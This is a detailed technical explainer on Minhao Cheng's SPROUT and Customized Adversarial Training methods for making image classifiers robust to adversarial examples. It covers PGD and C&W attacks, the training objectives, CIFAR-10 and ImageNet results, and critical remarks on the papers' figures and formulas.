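# Minhao Cheng's adaptive robust training: Self-Progressing Robust Training and Customized Adversarial Training

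## Adversarial training with a fixed attack, and what Cheng's group set out to change

Self-Progressing Robust Training (SPROUT) and Customized Adversarial Training (CAT) are two methods for training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. The computer scientist Minhao Cheng developed both with colleagues around 2020. The usual defence, adversarial training, attacks the classifier throughout training and makes it learn from the altered images. The standard version keeps the strength of the attack and the image labels fixed, while Cheng's methods adjust some of these during training. SPROUT softens the labels in a way that it learns as training proceeds. CAT gives each training image its own limit on how far the attack may change it, and softens the label to match. SPROUT never generates adversarial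 examples, so despite its name it has no schedule for introducing them.

CAT is the older of the two methods. Cheng, Lei and colleagues described it in a February 2020 preprint, *CAT*, and IJCAI published a revised version in July 2022. Cheng's co-authors were Qi Lei and Inderjit Dhillon, then at the University of Texas at Austin; Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research; and Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA. Cheng, Chen and colleagues followed with SPROUT in *Self-Progressing Robust Training* in December 2020, and the AAAI version came out in May 2021. Cheng did that work as an intern at IBM Research, with Chen, Hsieh, and Sijia Liu, Shiyu Chang and Payel Das of IBM Research as co-authors.

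Cheng finished his doctorate at UCLA in 2021, according to Penn State's page *Minhao Cheng*. He had moved to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology by the time of the IJCAI paper, and is now an assistant professor at Penn State. His recent work is mostly about language models. His 2025 and 2026 papers on ML Anthology's page *Cheng, Minhao* cover safety training, watermarks for generated code, vote rigging on a chatbot leaderboard and agents that search the web. The page also lists one more paper on an adaptive method for robustness, published in 2023. It covers "adaptive adversarial distillation" for student models (models that learn by imitating another model), and Cheng is the fifth of its six authors.

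### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples. They searched for tiny changes that would make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly, and they found one for every network and image they tried. Random noise is far less harmful. A classifier still got about half of handwritten digits right when noise made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought its accuracy to zero.

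Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such small changes matter because their effects add up. If a unit in the network sums *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*, then shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases it by ε*mn*. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Theorists are still studying why small changes matter, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

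The perturbation budget ε is the most an attacker may change any pixel, and the attacker may change every pixel by that much at once. Researchers usually put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, which equals eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for brightness. The budget is an imperfect stand-in for "too small to notice". Carlini and Wagner (2016) remark in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance measure captures human perception exactly.

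Two numbers then describe a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack with a stated budget, and it depends heavily on the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper behind today's standard method, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy. With the same attack budget each time, the same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. So a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on what the classifier would score against the worst possible attack, and the bound can be very loose. For example, an earlier defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new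 attacks succeeded against it every time.

### Two attacks: PGD and C&W

The multi-step attack in those figures is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs full access to the network, and it runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, its sign tells whether a higher or a lower value would make the network's error worse.
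3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the worse direction.
4. If a pixel now lies further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.

To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale. The one-step attack is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which uses a step of size ε.

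PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. That choice has a weakness. The gradient of this loss can shrink to almost nothing, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow, and *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) gives this as the reason why Carlini and Wagner looked for other losses. They compared seven objectives, and cross-entropy, until then the popular choice, did worst. Their own attack, the C&W attack, works on the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. In the form that aims at any wrong answer, the attacker tries to raise

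$$\max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x') - Z_y(x')$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $Z_j(x')$ is its score for class $j$, and $y$ is the correct class. The expression is the score of the strongest rival minus the score of the true class, and it turns positive exactly when the network makes a mistake.

The original attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Mądry and colleagues, and later Cheng and colleagues in one of the SPROUT tests, instead ran PGD with a fixed budget and replaced its cross-entropy loss with the score gap. Running both versions is useful because a defence may only spoil the gradients that one attack relies on (gradient masking) without removing the adversarial examples.

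### The standard objective

Goodfellow and colleagues were already training on adversarial examples in 2014. They gave half the weight in the loss to clean images and half to one-step adversarial examples, which they generated afresh against the current network. On handwritten digits this cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that with larger budgets the network overfits to such one-step examples and has no resistance to PGD at all. Their remedy was to train on PGD examples, and they wrote the aim down as a problem with two layers:

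$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in B(x_i,\varepsilon)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $x_i$ is one of them, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The classifier $f_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$. The set $B(x_i,\varepsilon)$ contains all images within the budget $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$, so $x_i'$ is a permitted alteration of $x_i$. The loss $\ell$, usually cross-entropy, measures how badly the prediction fits the label. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the alteration with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the trainer's search for weights that keep even that loss low.

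PGD approximately solves the inner problem for each batch of images, and the trainer then updates the weights as if the altered images were ordinary data. By Danskin's theorem, this lowers the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. This suggests that any much worse alteration would be hard to reach by following gradients.

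The other method Cheng's group compared its results with was TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and for its attacked copy. A tunable weight balances the two terms.

### Softened labels and the Dirichlet distribution

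Both SPROUT and CAT change the label $y_i$ as well, and both start from label smoothing, which Szegedy and a different set of co-authors introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). An ordinary label is "one-hot": it puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all the others. Smoothing mixes it with a second distribution $u$,

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,u$$

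where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and $u$ is usually uniform. Take ten classes, a picture of a cat, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The cat entry becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and each of the nine others becomes 0.01. The network no longer gains by pushing its confidence towards 100%.

Uniform smoothing treats every wrong answer alike, so the cat is as much a truck as it is a dog. Cheng's group wanted something more flexible and turned to the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves lists of probabilities that sum to one. It has one positive parameter per class, $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_K$, and if $z_s$ is the probability that a draw gives to class $s$, its average is

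$$\mathbb{E}[z_s] = \frac{\beta_s}{\beta_0}, \qquad \beta_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k$$

If the parameter for "cat" is 91 and the other nine are 1, the total is 100 and the average draw is the smoothed label from before, with 0.91 on cat and 0.01 on each other class. Individual draws vary around that average, and they vary more when the total is smaller. Parameters of 9.1 and 0.1 give the same average but much more variation. When all ten parameters are 1, every possible list of probabilities is equally likely. SPROUT learns the parameters during training, while CAT keeps them fixed and varies how much of the draw goes into each label.

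### The complaints against a fixed attack

The SPROUT paper first raises the problem of how much computation adversarial training takes. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so seven steps and one weight update take eight such passes, where ordinary training takes one. Cheng and colleagues measured training time for a Wide ResNet (a widened version of a common image network) on CIFAR-10 and found that each epoch took about ten times as long.

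They also object that adversarially trained models do best against the attack they trained on, citing work by Tramèr and Boneh and by Kang and colleagues. This objection is fair if "attack" means a kind or size of perturbation, but much weaker if it means another way of searching within the same limits. Mądry and colleagues had argued nearly the reverse, that a network robust to PGD should withstand any attack that works from gradients. Their CIFAR-10 results fit that view, with 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD and 46.8% under PGD with the C&W loss, but both attacks used the same pixel budget. When they varied the budget, accuracy on handwritten digits fell sharply soon after ε passed its training value.

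Mądry and colleagues themselves reported that PGD training works better with wide networks. Small networks that could learn the clean task well predicted the same class for every image after PGD training. For CIFAR-10, the group made its network's layers ten times wider.

The CAT paper takes up the other two fixed ingredients, the budget and the label. Some images lie close to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another, and others lie far from it. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fixed budget using two groups of points that a straight line separates with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with ε = 1 finds nearly the right line. With ε = 4, it misclassifies some of the points and the line is badly wrong. This is an extreme case, because the budget is more than twice the margin and no line could classify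 every point correctly under an attack that large. The effect on real images was milder. The group trained a VGG-16 network (an older and plainer design) on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, then attacked all three versions with a budget of 0.01. Robust accuracy on the training images was above 99% in every case, but on test images it fell from 69.8% to 69.1% to 66.0% as the training budget grew.

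Standard adversarial training labels each perturbed image with full confidence in its original class, however far the attack has pushed it. Cheng and colleagues argue that a good classifier should output [0.5, 0.5], not [1, 0], for an image exactly on the boundary between two classes. This is true of any classifier on its own boundary, almost by definition, but it does not quite settle what the training label should be. A cat with every pixel shifted by at most 8/255 is still plainly a cat to a person, and the purpose of robust training is to move the boundary away from it. A more practical argument is that a network that cannot yet move the boundary that far may learn better from a target it can reach, though this has to be tested by experiment.

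## SPROUT: learning the training labels instead of generating attacks

Standard adversarial training searches for the worst permitted change to each image. SPROUT instead searches for labels that are hard for the model to fit, and trains on images altered only at random. Cheng and colleagues describe SPROUT as one of a family of methods that replace each training example with something near it.

### One loss for many methods

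Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Vicinity risk minimization, which Chapelle and colleagues proposed in 2001, instead draws a new image and label, $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$, from a probability distribution around each original pair and minimises the average loss on those. It is the same as ordinary training if the distribution puts all its weight on the original pair.

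Cheng's group wrote the loss for the whole family as

$$H(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}, f) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\big[g(f(\tilde{x})_k)\big]\, h(\tilde{y}_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $f(\tilde{x})_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The functions $g$ and $h$ allow a method to adjust the prediction and the label. With both left out, this is the usual cross-entropy. The methods then differ mainly in which image and which label they train on:

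| Method | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $x$ | $y$ |
| Gaussian augmentation | $x$ plus random noise | $y$ |
| Label smoothing | $x$ | $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha u$ |
| Standard adversarial training | $\text{PGD}_\varepsilon(x)$ | $y$ |
| TRADES | $\text{PGD}_\varepsilon(x)$ | $(1-\alpha)y + \alpha f(\tilde{x})$ |
| Mixup | weighted average of two images | same average of their labels |
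| SPROUT | weighted average of two noisy images | random draw centred near the averaged label |

The TRADES entry in the table is only approximate. TRADES compares the attacked prediction with the clean one, but the table's formula omits the clean prediction, so it compares the attacked prediction with itself. The common notation makes it easy to see what each method changes, but it gives no reason to expect more robustness from one neighbourhood than from another.

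### One training step

For each batch of images, SPROUT does the following.

1. Add Gaussian noise, an independent random amount with standard deviation 0.1, to every pixel. On the 0-to-1 scale that is about three times the usual attack budget, but the noise has no direction chosen to do harm.
2. Apply Mixup. Pair up the images in the batch and replace each pair with $(1-\lambda)x_i + \lambda x_j$, then average the two labels in the same proportions. The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one image usually dominates.
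3. Draw the training label at random from $\text{Dirichlet}((1-\alpha)y + \alpha\beta)$, where $y$ is now the averaged label, $\alpha = 0.01$, and $\beta$ is a list of positive numbers, one per class.
4. Compute the loss, and take a gradient descent step on the network's weights $\theta$ to lower it.
5. Take one gradient ascent step on $\beta$ to raise the loss.

The values in $\beta$ start out random and change along with the network, which is the "self-progressing" part. Written as an objective, with $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ from steps 1 to 3, the aim is

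$$\min_\theta \max_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i;\, \theta)$$

This objective resembles that of adversarial training, but the inner maximization is a much smaller problem. On CIFAR-10, PGD finds a separate perturbation of 3,072 numbers for every image and starts again each time the image comes up. SPROUT adjusts ten numbers shared by the whole training set and carries them over from batch to batch. Cheng and colleagues also tried several ascent steps per batch, which took longer and brought no significant improvement.

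The budget ε limits what PGD may do to an image, but SPROUT's objective sets no such limit on $\beta$, another difference that the paper does not discuss. Fully maximising the objective over $\beta$ would move nearly all the label weight onto the class the network finds least plausible on average, regardless of the image. The labels stay informative only because $\beta$ never gets that far, so SPROUT, unlike adversarial training, depends on small, slow updates.

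The shared $\beta$ also weakens one of the arguments for the method. Cheng's group wanted labels that reflect how classes are related. After training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they multiplied the learned $\beta$ values in pairs and found high products among airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and low ones among bird, cat, deer and dog. They took this as a sign that related classes cluster. But $\beta$ is a single list, so the products within a group are high only because its members have high values. The vehicles had larger values than the animals, so the label for a picture of a cat had more weight on "truck" than on "dog".

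### A worked label, and a swapped formula

As an example without Mixup, a classifier with ten classes might train on a picture of a cat, with $\alpha = 0.01$ and every $\beta$ equal to 1. The Dirichlet parameter is then 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes, for a total of 1.09. The average label therefore gives 1/1.09, or about 0.92, to "cat" and a little under 0.01 to each other class. This is close to ordinary label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$.

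Individual draws differ a lot from the average because the total is so small. In about two thirds of them, "cat" gets more than 99% of the weight, and in about 6% it gets less than half. So in this example, SPROUT trains mostly on nearly one-hot labels and occasionally on a badly wrong one.

The algorithm box in both the preprint and the AAAI version swaps the two weights, giving $\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha y + (1-\alpha)\beta)$. With the same numbers, "cat" would get a parameter of 1 and the others 0.99 each. The average label would then be 0.101 for "cat" and 0.100 for every other class, so it would carry almost no information about the picture.

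The formula in the box is very probably a misprint. The running text has $(1-\alpha)$ on the true label throughout, and so does *Training Robust Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), IBM's patent on the method. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues also found that a large $\alpha$ can hurt robust accuracy and suggested that the labels become too uncertain, but under the formula in the box a larger $\alpha$ would make them more certain. This evidence is indirect, and only the code behind the results could settle the question. IBM's repository for the code, *SPROUT*, has been read-only since July 2024.

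CAT came out before SPROUT, but SPROUT was already under way by then. The patent also lists a SPROUT manuscript that the group submitted to the ICLR conference in September 2019, about five months before the CAT preprint.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison uses PGD with a budget of 0.03 and either 20 or 100 steps. The group used existing adversarially trained and TRADES models for the Wide ResNet and trained its own for VGG-16.

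| Network and training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.34% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16, standard adversarial | 80.32% | 36.63% | 36.29% |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 84.85% | 38.81% | 38.21% |
| VGG-16, SPROUT | 89.15% | 62.24% | 58.93% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 95.93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet, standard adversarial | 87.25% | 45.91% | 45.32% |
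| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.23% | 56.13% |
| Wide ResNet, SPROUT | 90.56% | 66.23% | 64.58% |

SPROUT trained without PGD examples, yet it beat both methods that train on them by 10 to 26 points at 20 steps and kept more clean accuracy. On VGG-16, however, going from 20 to 100 steps lowered SPROUT's accuracy by 3.3 points and that of the other two defences by less than one, so the shorter attack had missed more of SPROUT's adversarial examples and overstated its robustness by more.

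The group also ran a C&W attack that limits the overall size of the change (its Euclidean length) instead of the change to each pixel. SPROUT scored 85.2%, TRADES 82.6% and adversarial training 77.8%. This was a mild test, because the limit was 0.05 for the whole image, or about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values.

Four further tests, all with the Wide ResNet, used everyday image changes: a 10-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, and conversion to grey. SPROUT beat adversarial training on all four, by 0.6 to 4.6 points, and beat TRADES by more. Much of that lead comes from SPROUT's higher accuracy on clean images. Relative to each model's own clean accuracy, SPROUT lost 8.9 points on grey images, adversarial training lost 6.2, and TRADES lost 5.7. SPROUT also lost the most with extra contrast, and it lost the least of the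 three only on brightness. The undefended network had the highest accuracy on all four tests.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, SPROUT gained more from wider networks than adversarial training did, which fits poorly with their description of SPROUT as "less sensitive to network width". They trained versions of ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, at widths from the normal one up to about ten times that. At normal width, both methods stayed below 47% accuracy under PGD attack. As the networks grew wider, SPROUT pulled ahead by roughly 15 points. This result favours SPROUT for anyone with a large network, but it doesn't answer the complaint that robust training needs one.

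The paper opens with a chart that rates each method on five measures: clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD, accuracy under C&W, speed and resistance to everyday changes. The caption names VGG-16, but the chart mixes figures from VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet. The PGD accuracies (one of them slightly off) and the times are from VGG-16, while the contrast scores and SPROUT's clean accuracy of 90.56% are from the Wide ResNet. The clean accuracy listed for adversarial training, 84.92%, is TRADES's figure on the Wide ResNet in the main results. SPROUT would still lead the other defences if the chart used the right VGG-16 figures for clean accuracy. But the claim of "at least 20%" better accuracy under PGD holds only for VGG-16, since on the Wide ResNet the margin over TRADES is 10 points at 20 steps. The average scores are not very informative either, because the undefended network gets 0.67, although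 PGD reduces its accuracy to zero, and adversarial training gets 0.69.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and adversarial training on it takes a lot of computation. For the attack on ImageNet, the group used a version of PGD that pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. They trained the 152-layer network ResNet-152 and compared it only with an undefended network. An appendix to the preprint adds a comparison, on the smaller ResNet-50, with Free Adversarial Training, a method that trains on adversarial examples with less computation.

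| Network and training method | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 78.31% | 37.13% | 9.14% | 2.12% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-152, SPROUT | 74.23% | 65.24% | 52.86% | 35.04% | 12.18% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.15% | 24.37% | 3.54% | 0.90% | 0.40% |
| ResNet-50, Free Adversarial Training | 60.49% | 51.35% | 42.29% | 32.96% | 24.45% |
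| ResNet-50, SPROUT | 61.23% | 51.69% | 38.14% | 25.98% | 18.52% |

On ResNet-50, SPROUT matches adversarial training at the smallest perturbation size and does worse from 0.01 upwards. Cheng and colleagues call the two methods similar up to 0.01, but SPROUT is already four points behind there. They suspect poor tuning, because they reused the settings from ResNet-152. That is plausible, since SPROUT lowered clean accuracy by 15 points on ResNet-50 and only 4 on ResNet-152. Still, the ResNet-50 test is the paper's only direct comparison with adversarial training on ImageNet, and the AAAI version does not include it.

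For ResNet-152, the group knew of no public robust model to compare with, and training one required too much computation for them. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues had trained one the year before. Their paper, *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), reported 64.4% clean accuracy and 36.0% under 50-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. SPROUT's 35.0% at 0.015 is almost the same, and its clean accuracy is ten points higher. But Shafahi's group let the attack aim at any wrong class, which is harder to defend against.

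### Training time

SPROUT's other main claim is that it runs "at least 5×" faster than adversarial training. Cheng and colleagues timed ten epochs of each method on CIFAR-10 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training set):

| Training method | VGG-16 (seconds) | Wide ResNet (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 146.7 | 1,449.6 |
| SPROUT | 271.7 | 2,727.8 |
| Standard adversarial | 1,327.1 | 14,246.1 |
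| TRADES | 1,932.5 | 22,438.4 |
| Free Adversarial Training, 8 replays | 2,053.1 | 20,652.5 |

The claim is about right per epoch. Adversarial training took 4.9 times as long as SPROUT on VGG-16 and 5.2 times as long on the Wide ResNet, and TRADES took seven to eight times as long. SPROUT took nearly twice as long as ordinary training, which the group attributes to an extra backward pass for $\beta$. That extra pass may be avoidable, since the gradient for $\beta$ depends on the network only through its output, so one pass could compute both gradients.

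The ratio was also 1.9 on ImageNet, where ordinary training of ResNet-152 took 31,159 seconds and SPROUT took 59,202 (about 16 hours) on a machine with one GPU. These times are almost certainly too short for complete training runs, because Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 hours on four GPUs to train the much smaller ResNet-50 with a method that takes about as long as ordinary training.

These times per epoch leave out the training of the starting network. Unless they state otherwise, Cheng's group started SPROUT from a network that had already been through ordinary training, and anyone without one has to train it first. If both stages run for the same number of epochs, ten epochs of each take 4,177 seconds in total for the Wide ResNet, and the speed advantage over adversarial training shrinks from 5.2 times to 3.4. SPROUT also works from random weights, but the version that started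 from a trained network was the most robust at budgets of 0.02 and above.

The table is most misleading about Free Adversarial Training. PGD training computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights separately, but Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a single backward pass can supply both. Their method updates the weights and the perturbation together and repeats this $m$ times on the same batch, so the perturbation builds up over several steps as it does in PGD. They divide the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total work constant.

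With $m = 8$, one "epoch" of this method is therefore eight passes through the data. Dividing the measured times by eight gives 257 seconds per pass on VGG-16 and 2,582 on the Wide ResNet, both slightly less than SPROUT. Cheng's group remarked that the method may need fewer epochs, but the AAAI version omits the method's times. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a full run took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.8%, a percentage point higher than with PGD training, and clean accuracy was about a point lower.

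*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, January 2020) introduced a still simpler method. It used the one-step attack that earlier researchers had dismissed, but started it from a random point within the budget. Each batch then needs two backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights, the same number as SPROUT. With a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, the method trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes on one GPU. The SPROUT preprint came out eleven months later but does not compare against this method.

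Most of that saving came from the general speed-ups, not from the weaker attack. With the same schedule, arithmetic and fairly small network, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes. Mądry and colleagues' original code, which trains a larger network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Longer PGD training produced a more robust network, reaching 50.7% after 69 minutes, while the best one-step result was 46.1%.

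One-step training can suffer from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. In their tests, this happened when the attack started from the unaltered image or took steps of twice the budget. Researchers are still working on the problem. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, includes the plain one-step method as a baseline because it fails in this way. Free Adversarial Training is also still used, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), to avoid the overhead of PGD training.

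By the time SPROUT came out, training on adversarial examples no longer had to take ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and two methods could do it with about as much computation as SPROUT. The argument for SPROUT over these methods therefore depends on accuracy. SPROUT reaches 66% under 20-step PGD on the Wide ResNet, almost 20 points more than Free Adversarial Training achieved on a similar network. This comparison is fair only if PGD finds adversarial examples for SPROUT's network as reliably as it does for other networks.

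## CAT: a separate perturbation size and label for each training image

Unlike SPROUT, CAT attacks images during training, and it adjusts the strength of the attack for each image. In Cheng and colleagues' example of two groups of points, a fixed perturbation size of 4 distorted the line between the groups. CAT finds a good line even when the perturbation size can rise to 4, because it stops increasing the size for each point once attacks on that point succeed.

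In their VGG-16 results, test robustness fell as the training budget rose, which shows that a single budget can be too large. But training on every image at the smallest budget, 0.01, gave the best result, so the results do not show that different images need different budgets. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea more directly in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*. They split each training batch into 32 groups by the network's confidence in the correct class and changed the budget for one group at a time. Lowering it from 8/255 to 4/255 for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under C&W by 0.41. So some images benefit from weaker attacks, at least in one-step training, but the gain is small.

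### The algorithm, in two versions

Ideally, CAT would set each image's budget $\varepsilon_i$ to the smallest value at which an attack succeeds, which is the image's distance from the decision boundary. Finding that value would take a separate search for every image, so Cheng's group used a rule that needs less computation. Every $\varepsilon_i$ starts at zero. Each time an image comes up in training, CAT does the following.

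1. Raise the image's budget from $\varepsilon_i$ to $\varepsilon_i + \eta$, where $\eta$ is a small constant.
2. Attack the image within that budget, using ten PGD steps.
3. If the network still classifies the image correctly, keep the larger budget. If the attack succeeds, the 2020 preprint goes back to the old $\varepsilon_i$, while the 2022 paper resets it to zero.
4. If the budget is now above a fixed cap, lower it to the cap.
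5. Soften the label by an amount that depends on the new $\varepsilon_i$.
6. Update the network's weights on the attacked image and the softened label.

The label in step 5 is

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\, z, \qquad z \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1, \dots, 1)$$

where $y_i$ is the one-hot label, $c$ is a constant, and $z$ is a random list of class probabilities, with every possible list equally likely. An image that withstands a larger attack therefore gets a softer label.

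The experiments used $\eta = 0.005$, $c = 10$ and a cap of 8/255, or about 0.031. If the network classifies a picture of a cat correctly under every attack, the picture's budget grows by 0.005 per epoch and reaches the cap in the seventh, while the smoothing weight $c\,\varepsilon_i$ grows from 0.05 to about 0.31. At the cap, the average label has 0.72 on "cat" and 0.03 on each of the nine other classes. The cap is applied only after the attack, so from then on the attack has a budget of 0.036, slightly more than the usual 8/255.

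The two versions differ on harder images. Suppose attacks on an image succeed from 0.018 upwards. In both versions, the attacks at 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015 fail and the one at 0.020 succeeds. The 2020 rule keeps the budget at 0.015. If the network doesn't improve on this image, it keeps training on a version attacked at 0.020, with a smoothing weight of 0.15. The 2022 rule resets the budget to zero and the cycle starts again. Cheng and colleagues say the reset encourages the network to become more robust on such images.

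Because the label depends on the new budget, the reset gives an image that has just crossed the decision boundary a smoothing weight of zero, and so a fully confident label. The paper does not discuss this side effect, although its argument for softening labels was that an image on the boundary should not have a fully confident label. The 2022 paper also doesn't compare the two rules, and its Wide ResNet results for CAT are identical to results in the preprint, so the text doesn't make clear which rule produced them.

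### The mixed loss

CAT can train with ordinary cross-entropy (CAT-CE) or with a mixed loss (CAT-MIX), which adds a second term based on the C&W attack:

$$\text{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i'), \tilde{y}_i\big) + \max\Big\{\max_{j \neq y} Z_j(x_i') - Z_y(x_i'),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

$Z_j$ is again the network's raw score for class $j$, and $y$ is the correct class. The second term falls as the correct class's score rises above the highest score among the other classes, until the margin reaches $\kappa$, which Cheng's group set to 10.

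They added this term because networks trained on softened labels tended to do better against PGD than against C&W. The 2022 version attributes this to softened labels leaving a smaller gap between the score of the correct class and the others. For the average label at the cap, cross-entropy is lowest when the correct class leads by about 3.1. The new term lowers the loss by one for each point of extra lead, up to a lead of 10, while the softened label pulls back on any one class score by at most 0.31. CAT-MIX therefore largely overrides the limit that softened labels place on confidence.

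### The theorem and what it leaves open

Cheng and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why CAT should generalize well. They adapted it from Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*. It uses a "bilateral margin" $m(x,y)$, the smallest combined disturbance to a network's input and output that makes it misclassify $x$. In the form that follows from Wei and Ma's result, a network with no training errors satisfies, with high probability,

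$$\Pr[f_\theta(x) \neq y] \;\lesssim\; C\,(\log n)^2 \sqrt{A/n} \;+\; \zeta$$

where $n$ is the number of training images, $A$ is the average of $1/m^2$ over those images, $C$ measures how complex the possible networks are, $\zeta$ is a small remainder, and the sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. In words, the error rate on new images is low if the network is simple and few training images have small margins. Both versions of the CAT paper print the formula with two slips: the left side is the accuracy instead of the error rate, and the margin lacks its square.

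The theorem holds for any network that makes no training errors, however it was trained, so it isn't specific to CAT. Connecting it to CAT would require showing that CAT enlarges the smallest margins, which the paper neither proves nor measures. This isn't obvious, because CAT requires less robustness on hard images. The theorem also bounds the error only on clean images. Wei and Ma have a separate result for robust error, which the CAT paper does not use.

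Cheng's group did roughly measure the other factor, $C$, by multiplying together the sizes of the weights in each layer. Networks trained with fixed budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 had values 2.54, 3.53 and 1.39 times CAT's. CAT's network is the simplest by this measure, but the measure is a poor guide to generalization. Among the fixed-budget networks, the one trained at 0.03 had the lowest value but the worst test robustness. A product over layers can also grow exponentially with depth, the problem Wei and Ma designed their margin to avoid.

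### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison uses a Wide ResNet and a budget of 8/255. Cheng and colleagues took the figures for other methods from published papers.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.93% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 91.00% | 57.5% | 56.2% |
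| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | not reported |
| IAAT | 91.34% | 48.53% | 56.80% |
| CAT-CE | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| CAT-MIX | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

Both CAT variants beat the best earlier PGD result by almost 15 points. Compared with CAT-CE, the mixed loss in CAT-MIX lowers clean accuracy by about four points and raises accuracy under C&W by ten. The paper's introduction lists 73% accuracy under PGD, 71% under C&W and 93.48% on clean images together, but the C&W figure comes from CAT-MIX and the clean figure from CAT-CE. The 2022 version repeats this claim but omits the CAT-CE results, so 93.48% appears in none of its tables.

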